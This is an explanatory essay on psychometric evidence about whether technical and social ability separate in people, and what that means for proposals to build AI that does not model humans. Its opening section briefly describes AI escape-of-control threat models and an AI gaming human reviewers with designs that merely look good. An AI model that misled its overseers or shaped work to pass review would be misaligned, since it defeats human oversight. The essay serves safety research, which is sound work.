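# Human evidence on whether technical and social ability can come apart, and what it implies for machines

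## The question and the tests used to study it

Technical ability is skill in reasoning about objects, quantities, mechanisms and formal systems. Social ability is skill in understanding other people and in changing what they think or do. Psychologists have measured both for about a century. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern called the positive manifold and often summarised with a single statistical factor, g. But some people lose one kind of ability to a brain injury and keep the other. In autism, and among savants (people with one narrow skill far above their general level), the two abilities can differ widely from childhood.

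The same question arises about machines. Could an AI system design machinery at least as well as a human expert and still be poor at modelling or manipulating people? People who work on AI safety care about the answer because many of the ways an advanced system might escape control depend on influencing people, such as by misleading its operators or persuading someone to help it. This would be hard for a system that was excellent at engineering but did not understand people.

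### Proposals for machines that know little about people

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, gave one of the first descriptions of an AI with strong technical ability but limited social ability. He called it a behaviorist genie, where a "genie" is an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes one whose builders prevent it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. The hope is that this would make it less able to manipulate its programmers and somewhat less able to improve itself. It would also be less likely to simulate a person so closely that the simulation could suffer. It could still be extremely good at understanding material objects and technology, which Yudkowsky thinks would be enough for some achievements that would change the world's situation. In 2021, he argued with the researcher Richard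 Ngo over whether a machine would master science before it could take over the world.

Under this restriction, a machine could not help its makers work out what people value, because that requires thinking about minds. The makers would also need a reliable way to detect whenever the system began to model a human or anything humans had partly shaped, which includes most of what an engineer deals with. A sceptical commenter on the Arbital entry objects that hardly anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety. The commenter also argues that a system that is under control only as long as it never thinks about people has something deeply wrong with it, and that the fault will probably show up some other way.

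Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, proposed a simpler version in 2020, called "STEM AI". Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that it was not modelling anything else. Without complex models of human behaviour, the system would be much less able to trick people. Hubinger thought it might still have enormous economic value, since problems such as protein folding are purely technical. He also saw two serious drawbacks. A model limited to technical problems might still build other models that model the wider world. And a STEM AI could not help make later systems safe, because that work requires reasoning about humans, so it might speed up dangerous technology without speeding up the means of controlling it.

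Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), gave the most careful argument for why an AI's knowledge of people is a hazard. They imagine an AI that designs a mass transit system for a city, and human reviewers who approve the design. If the AI has no model of its reviewers, their approval is decent evidence that the design is good. If the AI does model them, it may have produced a design that is good at looking good, so the review is a much weaker independent check. They compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, so that a high mark reveals less about what the student knows. Their second argument is that any first attempt at an advanced system may differ from what its designers intended, and a faulty system that understands people can do worse things than one that does not. They write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation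 in design space."

They acknowledge that it is unclear how to tell a machine what people want without letting it learn something about those people. Technical problems can also involve people, as when a transit system has to serve passengers. Even abstract puzzles reveal something about their designers.

All three proposals assume that a system can reach high technical competence without social competence. They differ in how much they rely on the two being naturally separate. The behaviorist genie's designers would have to keep them apart deliberately, perhaps against a strong tendency for them to develop together. Kumar and Garrabrant also want to make models of people less likely to develop "by default", and suggest that an AI trained in computer-generated environments would be less likely to acquire them than one trained on human text and video. Human evidence is relevant to both versions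 of the assumption, though people did not get their abilities the way a machine does.

### What counts as social ability

"Good with people" covers at least three skills. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. Emotion recognition is the ability to identify feelings from faces, voices or bodies. Social influence is the ability to change what others believe or do, by persuasion, negotiation or deception.

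A result on one of these does not carry over to the others without further evidence. Someone may know exactly what a colleague believes and have no idea how to change it, or see that a friend is upset and misjudge why. Influence does not require understanding. For example, a company can run a hundred advertisements, count the sales from each and keep the best one without anybody knowing why it works. These distinctions matter for the safety argument because Kumar and Garrabrant claim that theory of mind and social influence lie close together in design space. That may well be true, but a finding that some group of people is bad at naming emotions would be little evidence either way.

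Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, describe theory of mind as an interconnected set of notions, "far from being a unitary construct". They note that psychologists have devised dozens of tasks to study it since the term appeared in 1978. Some of these tasks call on quick, inflexible processes, and others on slow, deliberate reasoning.

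### The tests

Raven's Progressive Matrices are the usual test of abstract reasoning. Each of the 36 items in the Advanced version is a three-by-three grid of patterns with the bottom-right one missing, and the test-taker picks the missing piece from eight options. An easy item might have one, two and three dots across every row, inside a shape that changes from circle to square to triangle down the columns. The answer is then three dots in a triangle. Harder items combine several rules at once. According to *The quadratic relationship between difficulty of intelligence test items and their correlations*, the skill lies in discovering the rules and then applying them. The test uses almost no words and requires no prior learning, so psychologists use it to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new abstract problems without relying on learned knowledge. Much of the research uses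 it as a stand-in for technical ability, but it is an imperfect one because technical work, such as designing a turbine, takes more than the reasoning the test measures.

The false-belief task is the classic test of theory of mind. In one example, a man puts his keys in a drawer and leaves the room. While he is out, his daughter moves them to a shelf. Participants must say where he will look for them when he comes back. The right answer is the drawer, and to give it they have to set aside their own knowledge of where the keys are. Adults find this very easy. When Strachan and colleagues gave newly written items to about fifty people, only five made an error, usually by leaving the answer too vague. The task can therefore show that someone lacks a basic skill, but it cannot rank ordinary adults. Performance also depends on the details of the story. When the same researchers changed them, for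 example by making the containers transparent, their human participants failed on half of the variants.

Researchers turned to harder material for adults. In *The "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" Test Revised Version*, Baron-Cohen, Wheelwright and colleagues (2001) presented 36 photographs that show only the strip of a face around the eyes. For each, the test-taker chooses which of four words best fits what the person is thinking or feeling. For one photograph of a man, the options are "serious", "ashamed", "alarmed" and "bewildered", and the correct answer is "serious". Guessing would yield about nine right answers out of 36. Baron-Cohen and colleagues call it an advanced theory of mind test, but they point out that it covers only the first stage, naming the mental state, and not what the state is about. A test-taker might recognise compassion, for example, without knowing whom it is for.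 In the terms used here, the test is closer to emotion recognition than to theory of mind.

The Eyes Test is very popular, with more than 7,500 citations by February 2024 according to Schmeidel, in *An accurate and inclusive test of mindreading*, but its validity is in doubt. Nobody knows what the people in the photographs were feeling, so the "correct" answer is the word that most of a panel of eight judges, and then most of a larger sample, chose. *It's past time to stop using the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test*, an essay in The Transmitter by researchers who had reviewed 1,461 studies that used the test, reports that 63 percent of those studies gave none of the main recognised kinds of evidence that it measures what it claims to. When another team let people describe the eyes in their own words, fewer than one answer in ten resembled the official one, compared with roughly 70 percent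 correct in the multiple-choice format. Test-takers may be finding the official answer by ruling out the other options. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of poor social understanding than much of the literature has assumed.

The adult version of the faux pas test, *Faux Pas Recognition Test* (Stone and Baron-Cohen, 1998), has twenty short stories, ten of which contain a social blunder. The examiner reads them aloud. In one, Jeanette gives her friend Anne a crystal bowl as a wedding present. A year later, at dinner at Anne's, Jeanette accidentally breaks the bowl and apologises. Anne tells her not to worry, saying that someone gave it to her for the wedding and she never liked it. The examiner then asks whether anyone said something awkward and, if so, who said it, why they shouldn't have and why they did. Two more questions test whether the listener understands what the characters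 know and feel, by asking whether Anne remembered who had given her the bowl and how Jeanette felt. Two final questions check that the listener followed the plot.

To spot the blunder, a person has to understand both what Anne didn't know and how Jeanette felt. Stone and Baron-Cohen advise against reporting a single total, since missing what Anne had forgotten is a different difficulty from missing Jeanette's hurt. The test also detects problems that the false-belief task misses. Baron-Cohen, O'Riordan and colleagues (1999), in *Recognition of faux pas by normally developing children*, gave a children's version to autistic children who could already pass false-belief tasks. According to a summary in *Same or different*, these children were significantly worse than other children at recognising the blunders but did about equally well on the stories that had none.

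None of these tests measures social influence. For that, researchers have to watch what a person gets others to do.

### Reading the scores

A raw score of 26 on the Eyes Test is hard to interpret without knowing other people's average score and the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores typically spread around the average. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average and about 95 percent within two. In Baron-Cohen and colleagues' general-population sample, the average was 26.2 and the standard deviation was 3.6, so roughly two thirds of people should score between 22.6 and 29.8.

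The IQ scale applies the same idea to intelligence tests. Test publishers convert raw scores so that the population average is 100 and one standard deviation is 15 points. An IQ of 115 is one standard deviation above average, higher than about 84 percent of people, and 130 is two above, higher than about 98 percent. Standard deviations make it possible to compare scores on otherwise unrelated tests. The 15 autistic adults in the same study had an average IQ of 115. Their average on the Eyes Test was 21.9, about 1.2 standard deviations below the general sample, which would be around 82 on an IQ-style scale. Their scores were also spread nearly twice as widely as the general sample's, so some of them probably did perfectly well despite the low average.

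A correlation, written r, describes how closely two scores go together across a group of people. It ranges from −1 to 1. At 1, a person's score on one test exactly determines their score on the other. At 0, the scores have no straight-line relationship, and below 0, high scores on one test tend to go with low scores on the other. Peterson and Miller (2012), in *The Eyes Test as a Measure of Individual Differences*, gave 42 students a vocabulary test and a shortened Eyes Test and found a correlation of 0.49. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two scores have in common, here about a quarter. A correlation of 0.49 also means that students one standard deviation above average in vocabulary can be expected to score, on average, about half a standard deviation above average on the Eyes Test.

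A correlation of 0.49 leaves room for many exceptions. If both scores follow bell curves, nearly three in ten of the people who score one standard deviation above average on the first test are below average on the second. The share falls to about one in twenty among people who score three standard deviations above average on the first test.

Correlations also depend on who takes part. The students' IQs had a standard deviation of about 10, compared with 15 in the population, and a narrower range of scores tends to lower a correlation. Peterson and Miller estimated that the correlation in the whole population would be nearer 0.64. The original study of the revised Eyes Test found a correlation with IQ of only 0.09, but it reported IQs for just 29 people, which is too few to settle much. About half of them were autistic. The autistic and non-autistic groups had nearly identical average IQs,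 but their average Eyes Test scores differed by nine points. Combining two such groups pulls the correlation towards zero, however strong it is within each group.

The choice of test matters at least as much. In those same 42 students, scores on a matrices test like Raven's correlated with the Eyes Test at 0.18, too weakly to rule out chance. Peterson's group pooled studies that had used the Eyes Test alongside the faux pas test or a similar set of stories and found a correlation of 0.29, so two measures that are both called tests of theory of mind shared less than a tenth of their variation.

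### Differences between people and separations within a person

A correlation between two abilities shows whether people who are better than average at one are usually better at the other, but not whether one ability needs the other to work. The lengths of people's left and right legs correlate almost perfectly because the same genes and childhood nutrition shape both, yet a person can lose one leg in an accident and keep the other unharmed.

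The other kind of evidence comes from a single person, or a group with the same condition, in whom one ability is impaired and another is spared. Psychologists call this a dissociation. The Eyes Test study contains a small example. The autistic adults did badly at judging mental states from photographs, but every one of them scored at least 33 out of 36 when judging from the same photographs whether each person was a man or a woman. Poor eyesight or lack of effort therefore cannot explain their difficulty with mental states. However, judging sex may simply be the easier task, since non-autistic adults in the pilot scored close to the maximum on it, and a general weakness may lower scores on a hard task without affecting scores on an easy one.

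Correlations and dissociations can both be sound evidence and still suggest different answers. Technical and social ability could correlate strongly across the population even if they rest on separate mechanisms, so that an injury could impair one and spare the other. They could also correlate weakly yet depend on some shared process whose failure would impair both. For a machine, the correlation bears on whether social skill is likely to develop alongside technical skill when nobody has tried to prevent it, provided that whatever links the two in people also operates in the machine. The dissociations bear on whether a system can have one ability without the other at all.

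## How the general factor is calculated and what could cause it

The English psychologist Charles Spearman described the positive manifold at the start of the twentieth century. Spearman (1904), in *General Intelligence*, studied pupils at a preparatory school. He had their rankings in four school subjects and in music, and he tested how small a difference in pitch they could hear. For pitch, he used the 22 pupils who took music lessons. These are his correlations, with the loadings that later analysts calculated from them in the bottom row:

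| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | |
| Loading | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Every correlation in the table is positive. Musical talent even correlates more strongly with mathematics than with pitch perception. Classics has the highest correlation with every other measure, followed by French, English and mathematics.

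We would expect that order if all six measures depended on one shared source, some more heavily than others. Psychologists call the shared source a factor, and a measure's loading is its correlation with the factor. If two measures have nothing else in common, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings. The loadings of classics and French multiply to 0.84, and the actual correlation was 0.83. For mathematics and music, the product is just under 0.5 and the actual correlation was 0.51. Spearman concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate because they all draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He did not say what this function was, but it later became known as g, the general factor.

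Spearman also believed that errors of measurement made the connection look weaker than it was. To correct for this, he divided the correlation between two things by a figure based on how well repeated measurements of each agreed. He checked the method by having a man and a woman shoot at the same series of marks on a target. Their hits correlated at only 0.52 because neither was a perfect shot. The correction raised this to 1.00, which was right because they had aimed at the same marks. When he applied the formula to intelligence and sensory discrimination at two schools, he got 1.01 and 1.04. No real correlation can exceed 1, so his data were rough.

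### Calculating the factor

The calculation is easiest to follow when all the correlations are equal. Suppose a large group of people take six tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.35. We scale each test to have a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1, so the six tests have a total variance of 6. Then we add up each person's six scores.

If the tests were unrelated, the variance of these sums would also be 6. But people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so the sums spread out more. There are 15 pairs of tests, and each pair adds twice its correlation, so the variance is 6 + 30 × 0.35 = 16.5. Dividing by six, to put the sum on the same scale as a single test, gives 2.75. Adding up a single row of the table gives the same number, 1 + 5 × 0.35. This number is called the first eigenvalue. One combined score therefore captures 2.75 of the 6 units of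 variance, or 46 percent. Five further combinations, each unrelated to the others, capture about 11 percent each. In real batteries of mental tests, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50 percent.

When the correlations differ, some tests should get more weight than others. A computer can start with equal weights, add up each test's weighted correlations with the whole set, use those totals as the new weights, and repeat until the weights stop changing relative to one another. Tests that correlate most strongly with the rest end up with the largest weights and the highest loadings.

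In the example, each test has a loading of 0.68. This is slightly too high, because each test is part of the sum it correlates with. A stricter method uses only the variance the tests share and gives loadings of 0.59, the square root of 0.35. The general factor then accounts for 35 percent of the total variance instead of 46. Published percentages therefore depend partly on the method and the number of tests. With twenty tests that all correlate at 0.35, the first method would give 38 percent.

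The statistician Cosma Shalizi argues in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) that a figure like 46 percent is not strong evidence that one thing lies behind all the scores. Any table of positive correlations must produce a general factor on which every test has a positive loading. He had a computer generate a thousand tables of random positive correlations between five imaginary tests, with no common cause behind them. On average, one factor accounted for 47 percent of the variance. With six tests, the average was 43 percent. When he kept the correlations below 0.5, the average for five tests fell to 29 percent. The figure therefore reflects how strong the correlations are, but it adds no information to them. The positive correlations themselves still need to be explained.

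The choice of tests also affects the result. In Shalizi's first random table, one of the five tests had a loading of only 0.28. When he dropped it, the share of variance the factor accounted for rose from 56 to 68 percent. A publisher who removes tests that fit badly with the others will therefore make g look more important.

### Loadings and the hierarchy of abilities

Loadings on g usually range from 0.10 to 0.90, with an average of about 0.60. Raven's matrices are near the top at around 0.80, and vocabulary tests also have high loadings. More complex versions of a task tend to have higher loadings. Repeating digits backwards, for example, has a higher loading than repeating them in order. Total IQ scores correlate with g scores at above 0.95, which is why people often use the two terms interchangeably.

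g and the peculiarities of each test are not enough to explain all the correlations, although Spearman first thought they would be. In one set of Scottish results on a widely used adult intelligence test, arranging coloured blocks to match a pattern had a loading of 0.70, and assembling a cut-up picture had one of 0.56. If g were all the two tasks shared, they would correlate at 0.39. They correlated at 0.58, presumably because both need spatial skill.

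Psychologists now arrange abilities in three layers, most often using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. Narrow skills are at the bottom. Above them are broad abilities, which group related skills and include spatial ability, verbal ability, fluid intelligence and learned knowledge. The broad abilities correlate with one another, and g, at the top, summarises those correlations. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* puts g's share of the variance at 40 to 60 percent, which leaves plenty of room for people to be better at some things than others. Whether social ability belongs in the hierarchy, and how close to g, is a separate question.

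John Horn, one of the three psychologists after whom the model is named, did not believe in its top layer, the general factor (g). He accepted that the broad abilities correlate, but thought this was because it is hard to devise a test that uses only one of them. The correlations cannot show whether he was right, because several overlapping factors without g can describe them equally well.

### One general ability

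The simplest explanation is that g is a real property of a person that affects performance on every mental test. In the worked example, each score would be 0.59 times the person's general ability plus something specific to the test. Any two tests would then correlate at 0.59 × 0.59, or 0.35.

Spearman compared this property to mental energy. Arthur Jensen, the most prominent later defender of g, thought it was the speed or efficiency of the brain's processes. He argued that g could not be an accident of which tests were chosen. In *g: Artifact or Reality?* (1986), he reported that different batteries produce much the same factor if their tests are fairly numerous and varied. Wendy Johnson and colleagues later gave the same people several batteries and found that the general factors mostly correlated at 0.95 or higher. The exception was a battery containing only matrix puzzles, for which some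 correlations were as low as 0.79. People with higher g scores also tend to react faster on very simple tasks, such as pressing a button to show whether a light is red or blue. This fits Jensen's idea, since such tasks need almost no knowledge or reasoning.

The main difficulty is that nobody has identified the property. Total brain volume correlates with g at only 0.3 to 0.4. Some studies have found that g is nearly the same thing as working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, but researchers who pooled many studies found a considerably weaker relationship. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues complain in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (2017) that after a century there is still no agreed account of where g comes from, how it works in the brain or how it develops.

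A factor can be a real cause of the scores it is calculated from, or only a summary of them. When several mediocre thermometers show the same rooms as warm, it is because temperature is real and affects all of them. An economic index summarises many figures that rise and fall together, but it does not cause any company to do well. The general factor, g, is like temperature on the first explanation and more like the index on the other three.

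### Many shared elements

Tests can correlate because they draw on some of the same abilities, even if those abilities are unrelated to each other. An essay in Cato Unbound (2007) gives an example with two independent abilities. If every test uses some of each, every pair of tests will correlate positively, most strongly when both tests rely mainly on the same ability. This could easily happen with tests of social and technical ability. For example, the Eyes Test requires people to know what words such as "bewildered" mean, so it may correlate with other tests partly through vocabulary.

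The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson took this idea much further, beginning with experiments with dice in the 1910s. A simple example is a mind with 1,000 elements, which Thomson called "bonds". He did not commit himself to what they were, and they might be inherited traits, acquired habits or pieces of knowledge. People differ on every element, and being strong on one makes a person no more likely to be strong on another. If two tests each draw on 500 elements, chosen at random and independently, about 250 will be in both sets. These supply half of the variation in each score, so the tests will correlate at about 0.5, even though nobody in this example has a general ability that affects all of the elements.

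*A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) gives the general rule that if two tests draw on proportions p and q of the elements, their expected correlation is the square root of p × q. A test that uses 80 percent of the elements and one that uses 20 percent should correlate at 0.4. Six tests that each draw on a random 35 percent would correlate at about 0.35, as in the worked example.

Tredoux nevertheless criticizes the theory, arguing that Thomson assumed the general ability he was trying to do without. Every bond has to be able to help with any test, so each one is already a small piece of general ability. Chance decides which bonds a test uses, but Thomson had to build in how many it uses, and the size of the correlations depends on that number. Tredoux also questions how a mind could solve a problem using a random set of elements, since difficult problems usually have steps that depend on one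 another, and something has to coordinate the work.

The coordination problem is a good objection to sampling as a theory of how people think. Shalizi, who uses a version of Thomson's model, said he did not mean it as a serious depiction of thought. He wanted to show that the usual evidence for g would look the same without a single dominant cause. Tredoux's point about pieces of general ability matters less for whether abilities can separate. A person could lose some of a thousand independent pieces and keep the rest, but a fault in a single general ability would affect everything that relied on it.

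Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck thought that brain injuries were evidence against Thomson's sampling theory. If every test draws at random on much of the mind, losing a few hundred elements should lower all scores a little, yet brain damage sometimes impairs one skill and spares others. They also said that scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, although the tasks are almost identical, while some very different tests correlate strongly. Van der Maas and colleagues question how solid these correlation findings are. The injury argument counts mainly against purely random sampling, because local damage can have specific effects if related tasks draw on particular groups of elements.

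Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) revived Thomson's theory in a modern form in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*. A later paper, *Measuring mental capacity*, found that Thomson's model and Spearman's are "statistically indistinguishable", even though they describe the brain in radically different ways. More test scores of the usual kind will therefore not show which model is right.

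### Abilities that help one another grow

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation, called mutualism, in 2006. They suggested that abilities start out unrelated and come to correlate because each helps the others develop. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations and so gets more practice at reasoning. Better reasoning then helps the child work out what new words mean.

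They borrowed their equation from ecology, where it describes species that benefit from each other's presence:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is a person's current level of one ability, aᵢ is how fast it grows, and Kᵢ is the level it would reach on its own, which depends on genes and environment. The first part of the equation describes growth that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off at Kᵢ. The second part adds the help from every other ability j, and Mᵢⱼ is the strength of that help. Growth stops when the two parts cancel out, which happens when

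xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Each ability therefore ends up at its own limit plus a contribution from the others. For example, if one person's two abilities would each reach 10 alone and help each other with a strength of 0.2, both reach 12.5. A second person with limits of 12 and 10 reaches about 14.6 and 12.9. Their second ability is higher than the first person's even though its own limit is the same.

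Across a population, this mutual help is enough to produce a positive manifold even if the limits are unrelated. With six abilities whose limits vary equally, mutual help of only about 0.09 gives correlations of 0.35. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that when all the links are equally strong, mutualism predicts exactly the same table of correlations as a single factor with equal loadings. They also say that the links can be few and weak, and that some can be negative. This helps the theory, because training one skill usually does little for others.

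Mutualism makes the distinctive prediction that, over time, each ability helps the others grow. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* reports a study of 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. People with larger vocabularies at the start made greater gains in matrix reasoning, and people who reasoned better made greater gains in vocabulary. Mutualism fitted the results better than the theory that g drove both abilities, or that people simply used their reasoning ability to learn words. This is probably the best evidence that distinguishes mutualism from the other explanations. But the researchers did not change anyone's vocabulary to see whether reasoning improved, so something else, such as better schooling, may have contributed to both.

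If abilities become correlated because gains in one lead to gains in others, as mutualism proposes, the correlations should be weaker in young children and grow stronger with age. The psychologist Gilles Gignac objected that g is already stable from about age three. Van der Maas and a colleague published a rebuttal arguing that Gignac's main premise was wrong. Other critics think it is hard to explain through mutualism why tests with higher loadings on g also tend to be more heritable.

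### Overlapping processes

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016. Like Thomson, they think tests correlate because they use some of the same processes, but they think tests draw on some processes more than others. Some are specific to one kind of material, such as words or shapes. Others, such as keeping attention on a goal and ignoring distractions, are useful for nearly everything.

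A vocabulary test and a spatial puzzle may share few specific processes, but both require attention. Two spatial puzzles also share spatial processes, so their scores correlate more strongly. This produces the hierarchy of abilities without a general ability at the top. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* explains that the general processes overlap more with the specific ones than the specific ones do with each other. According to *The Relationship between Theory of Mind and Intelligence* (Navarro, Goring and Conway, 2021), g is therefore the result of many processes that contribute to test scores, and no test measures only one process.

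The theory fits the close relationship between g and working memory, which depends heavily on controlling attention. It can also explain why Raven's matrices load highly on g, because finding several rules at once requires people to keep track of partial answers. It can account for the effects of specific injuries better than random sampling can, since an injury that destroys spatial processes should lower spatial scores but leave vocabulary intact.

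However, if a few attention processes contribute to nearly every test, they look rather like a general ability, and Jensen could reasonably say that Kovacs and Conway had found what he was looking for. Kovacs and Conway answer that these are several processes and that none of them is intelligence as a whole. The pattern of scores alone fits several theories, so to test this one, researchers need to measure the processes separately and show that they explain the correlations between tests.

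The four explanations may be compatible. Van der Maas and colleagues think it inevitable that tests share some processes and implausible that abilities never help each other develop. They have proposed a combined model in which abilities reinforce one another, tests draw on several abilities at once, and a few abilities, such as working memory, have more influence than the rest. This model seems more likely to be right than any single explanation. Under it, two abilities could correlate partly because one helped the other develop years ago, even if an adult no longer needs one to use the other.

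### Variation between people and the parts of a mind

Two abilities can correlate because the same causes shape both, even if neither needs the other to work, just as the lengths of people's left and right legs do. A general factor can arise in the same way. Suppose that half of the variation in how well each of people's lungs, kidneys, heart and liver works comes from their general health, and half from causes that affect only that organ. The function of any two of these organs will then correlate at 0.5 across the population, and factor analysis will find a strong general factor, even though no single organ does the work of all four.

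The method works on any table of measurements, whether they come from people, cars or language models. Shalizi gives his students data on ten features of different car models. The main factor correlates positively with features such as price, engine size and number of passengers, and negatively with fuel economy. It is easy to interpret as size, but no single part of a car produces both the horsepower and the seats.

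People often forget that a factor found by comparing people's intelligence test scores may not correspond to anything within each person. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* notes that the theory of general intelligence treats g, which comes from such comparisons, as something that operates within each person. Van der Maas and colleagues likewise warn that a single factor in test scores does not imply a single intelligence module in the brain. Such a module could exist, but researchers would need other evidence to find it.

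Correlations can also fail to reveal something that abilities share. Every written test requires reading, so someone who lost the ability to read would fail them all. But if everyone in a study reads fluently, differences in reading will contribute almost nothing to the correlations between their scores.

### Weaker correlations among the very able

The average correlation in a population may not apply to its most capable members. In 1927, Spearman reported that twelve mental tests had an average correlation of 0.47 among 78 ordinary children and 0.78 among 22 children with intellectual disabilities. He thought g mattered less as ability increased, an idea now known as Spearman's law of diminishing returns. One possible reason is that when many abilities depend on the same thing, a serious problem with it will hold all of them back, while someone without such a problem can be much better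 at some things than others.

Psychologists largely neglected the idea until 1989, when Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel found the same pattern in two widely used intelligence tests. The average correlation between subtests fell from about 0.7 among people with IQs below 78 to about 0.4 among those above 122. But dividing people into groups by IQ can distort the comparison, because the boundaries are arbitrary and a group with a narrower range of scores tends to have weaker correlations. A test that is too easy for its most able takers also hides differences between them, because many get nearly full marks.

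In 2009, Elliot Tucker-Drob tried to avoid the problem of grouping by using a model in which the relationship between g and each ability could change gradually as g increased. In a nationally representative American sample, the general factor accounted for about 75 percent of the variation in seven abilities among adults with very low IQs, but only about 30 percent among those with very high IQs. Diego Blum and Heinz Holling later combined the results of many studies and also found weaker correlations at higher ability, though the difference was smaller. They expected the average correlation between tests to be about 0.15 lower in a group whose average intelligence was 30 IQ points higher.

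The direction of the effect is fairly well supported, but its size is less certain. A drop of 0.15 would reduce the correlations in the worked example from 0.35 to 0.20, and the general factor's share of the variance from 46 to 33 percent. Very able people should therefore have somewhat more uneven abilities than the population as a whole, although someone exceptional at one kind of mental test will still usually be better than average at the others.

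## How strongly social ability correlates with technical ability

Psychologists have tried to measure social intelligence since about 1920. For decades they struggled to show that their tests measured anything besides general intelligence, and in 1960 Lee Cronbach, a leading expert on psychological testing, wrote that "this line of approach is fruitless". Interest revived in the 1980s and 1990s with research on nonverbal communication and emotional intelligence. Researchers have now given enough people both social and technical tests to estimate how strongly the two abilities correlate.

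### Tests about people and tests about things

*Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?* (Bryan and Mayer, 2021) is a meta-analysis of 2,322 correlations from 87 studies, with about 24,600 participants. It sorts the tests into people-centred, thing-centred and mixed groups.

The people-centred group contained tests of emotional intelligence (recognising, understanding and managing emotions), social intelligence (such as reading body language or predicting how a social situation will turn out) and personal intelligence (understanding personalities, including one's own). Bryan and Mayer accepted only tests with right and wrong answers, which ruled out questionnaires in which people rate how good they are with others. The thing-centred group contained tests of fluid intelligence, spatial ability and quantitative knowledge, such as Raven's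 matrices and the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admissions exam. The mixed group covered vocabulary and comprehension, reading and writing, and retrieval from long-term memory, because people use these skills to think about both people and things. Bryan and Mayer excluded tests of speed and short-term memory from the comparison because those abilities help with almost everything.

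These are the average correlations within and between the groups, after a correction for measurement error:

| | People-centred | Mixed | Thing-centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| People-centred | 0.43 | | |
| Mixed | 0.36 | 0.62 | |
| Thing-centred | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.74 |

All the averages are positive, so the positive manifold extends to social ability. But the link between the people-centred and thing-centred groups is the weakest in the table. Someone's score on one technical test predicts their score on another well, with a correlation of 0.74, but predicts their score on a social test poorly, since the two share only about 8 percent of their variation.

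However, the people-centred tests do not form a tight group. They correlate with one another at 0.43, only a little more than with vocabulary and reading. This is mainly because tests of social intelligence correlate weakly with almost everything. They correlated with tests of emotional intelligence at 0.23, less than with fluid intelligence (0.30), and even with each other at only 0.33. Cronbach had worried about the opposite problem, that social intelligence would turn out to be general intelligence under another name. Emotional and personal intelligence correlated at 0.70, but that average came from three correlations in a sample of 352 people.

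The kind of technical skill made little difference to the correlation. Fluid intelligence correlated with social and emotional intelligence at about 0.3. Quantitative knowledge, which is closer to what an engineer uses, correlated at 0.22 with social intelligence and 0.24 with emotional intelligence. For spatial ability, the correlations were 0.29 and 0.17, respectively.

Some of the sorting is debatable. Bryan and Mayer counted fluid intelligence as thing-centred because its tests usually involve abstract patterns, but people also need to reason to work out what someone else intends. They classed the Eyes Test as a measure of emotional intelligence but said they could have justified calling it personal intelligence. They also suggest that the mixed group may fall in the middle only because people need verbal ability to understand the test questions in the other two groups. Their factor analysis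 of six of the abilities found a general factor, followed by a split between people-centred and thing-centred abilities. This result adds little evidence, because the averages came from different sets of studies and the calculation kept producing impossible loadings above 1.

### Correcting for unreliable tests

Luck affects every test score, since a test-taker may guess well, misread a question or sleep badly the night before. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that does not come from such random error. One way to estimate it is to correlate people's scores on two equivalent versions of the test. Random errors on one test are unrelated to those on another, so they make the correlation between two tests lower than the correlation between the abilities the tests measure.

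The standard form of Spearman's correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

For example, suppose the Eyes Test correlates with an intelligence test at 0.24, and their reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.9. Dividing 0.24 by the square root of 0.6 × 0.9, which is 0.735, gives a corrected correlation of 0.33. If the Eyes Test's reliability were 0.5, the corrected correlation would be 0.36, and if it were 0.8, it would be 0.28.

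Social tests need this correction more than technical ones do. In Bryan and Mayer's collection, the average reliability was 0.63 for tests of social intelligence and 0.74 for emotional intelligence. One test of social intelligence had a reliability of just 0.10. Correcting the correlation between that test and one with a reliability of 0.9 would more than triple it, so a chance correlation of 0.2 would become 0.67. Bryan and Mayer acknowledge that such corrections may have distorted some of their results.

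The correction also leaves other errors in place. If two tests correlate partly because both depend on vocabulary, the correction will increase that part of the correlation too. A narrow range of participants, by contrast, lowers the correlation. University students took part in 58 of the 87 studies, and they differ less in intelligence than the whole population does. If their technical scores were as narrowly spread as the IQs of Peterson and Miller's students, a correlation of 0.29 among them would correspond to about 0.41 in the population. Some samples were broader than that, so the right figure is probably between 0.29 and 0.41.

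### Emotional intelligence as a broad ability

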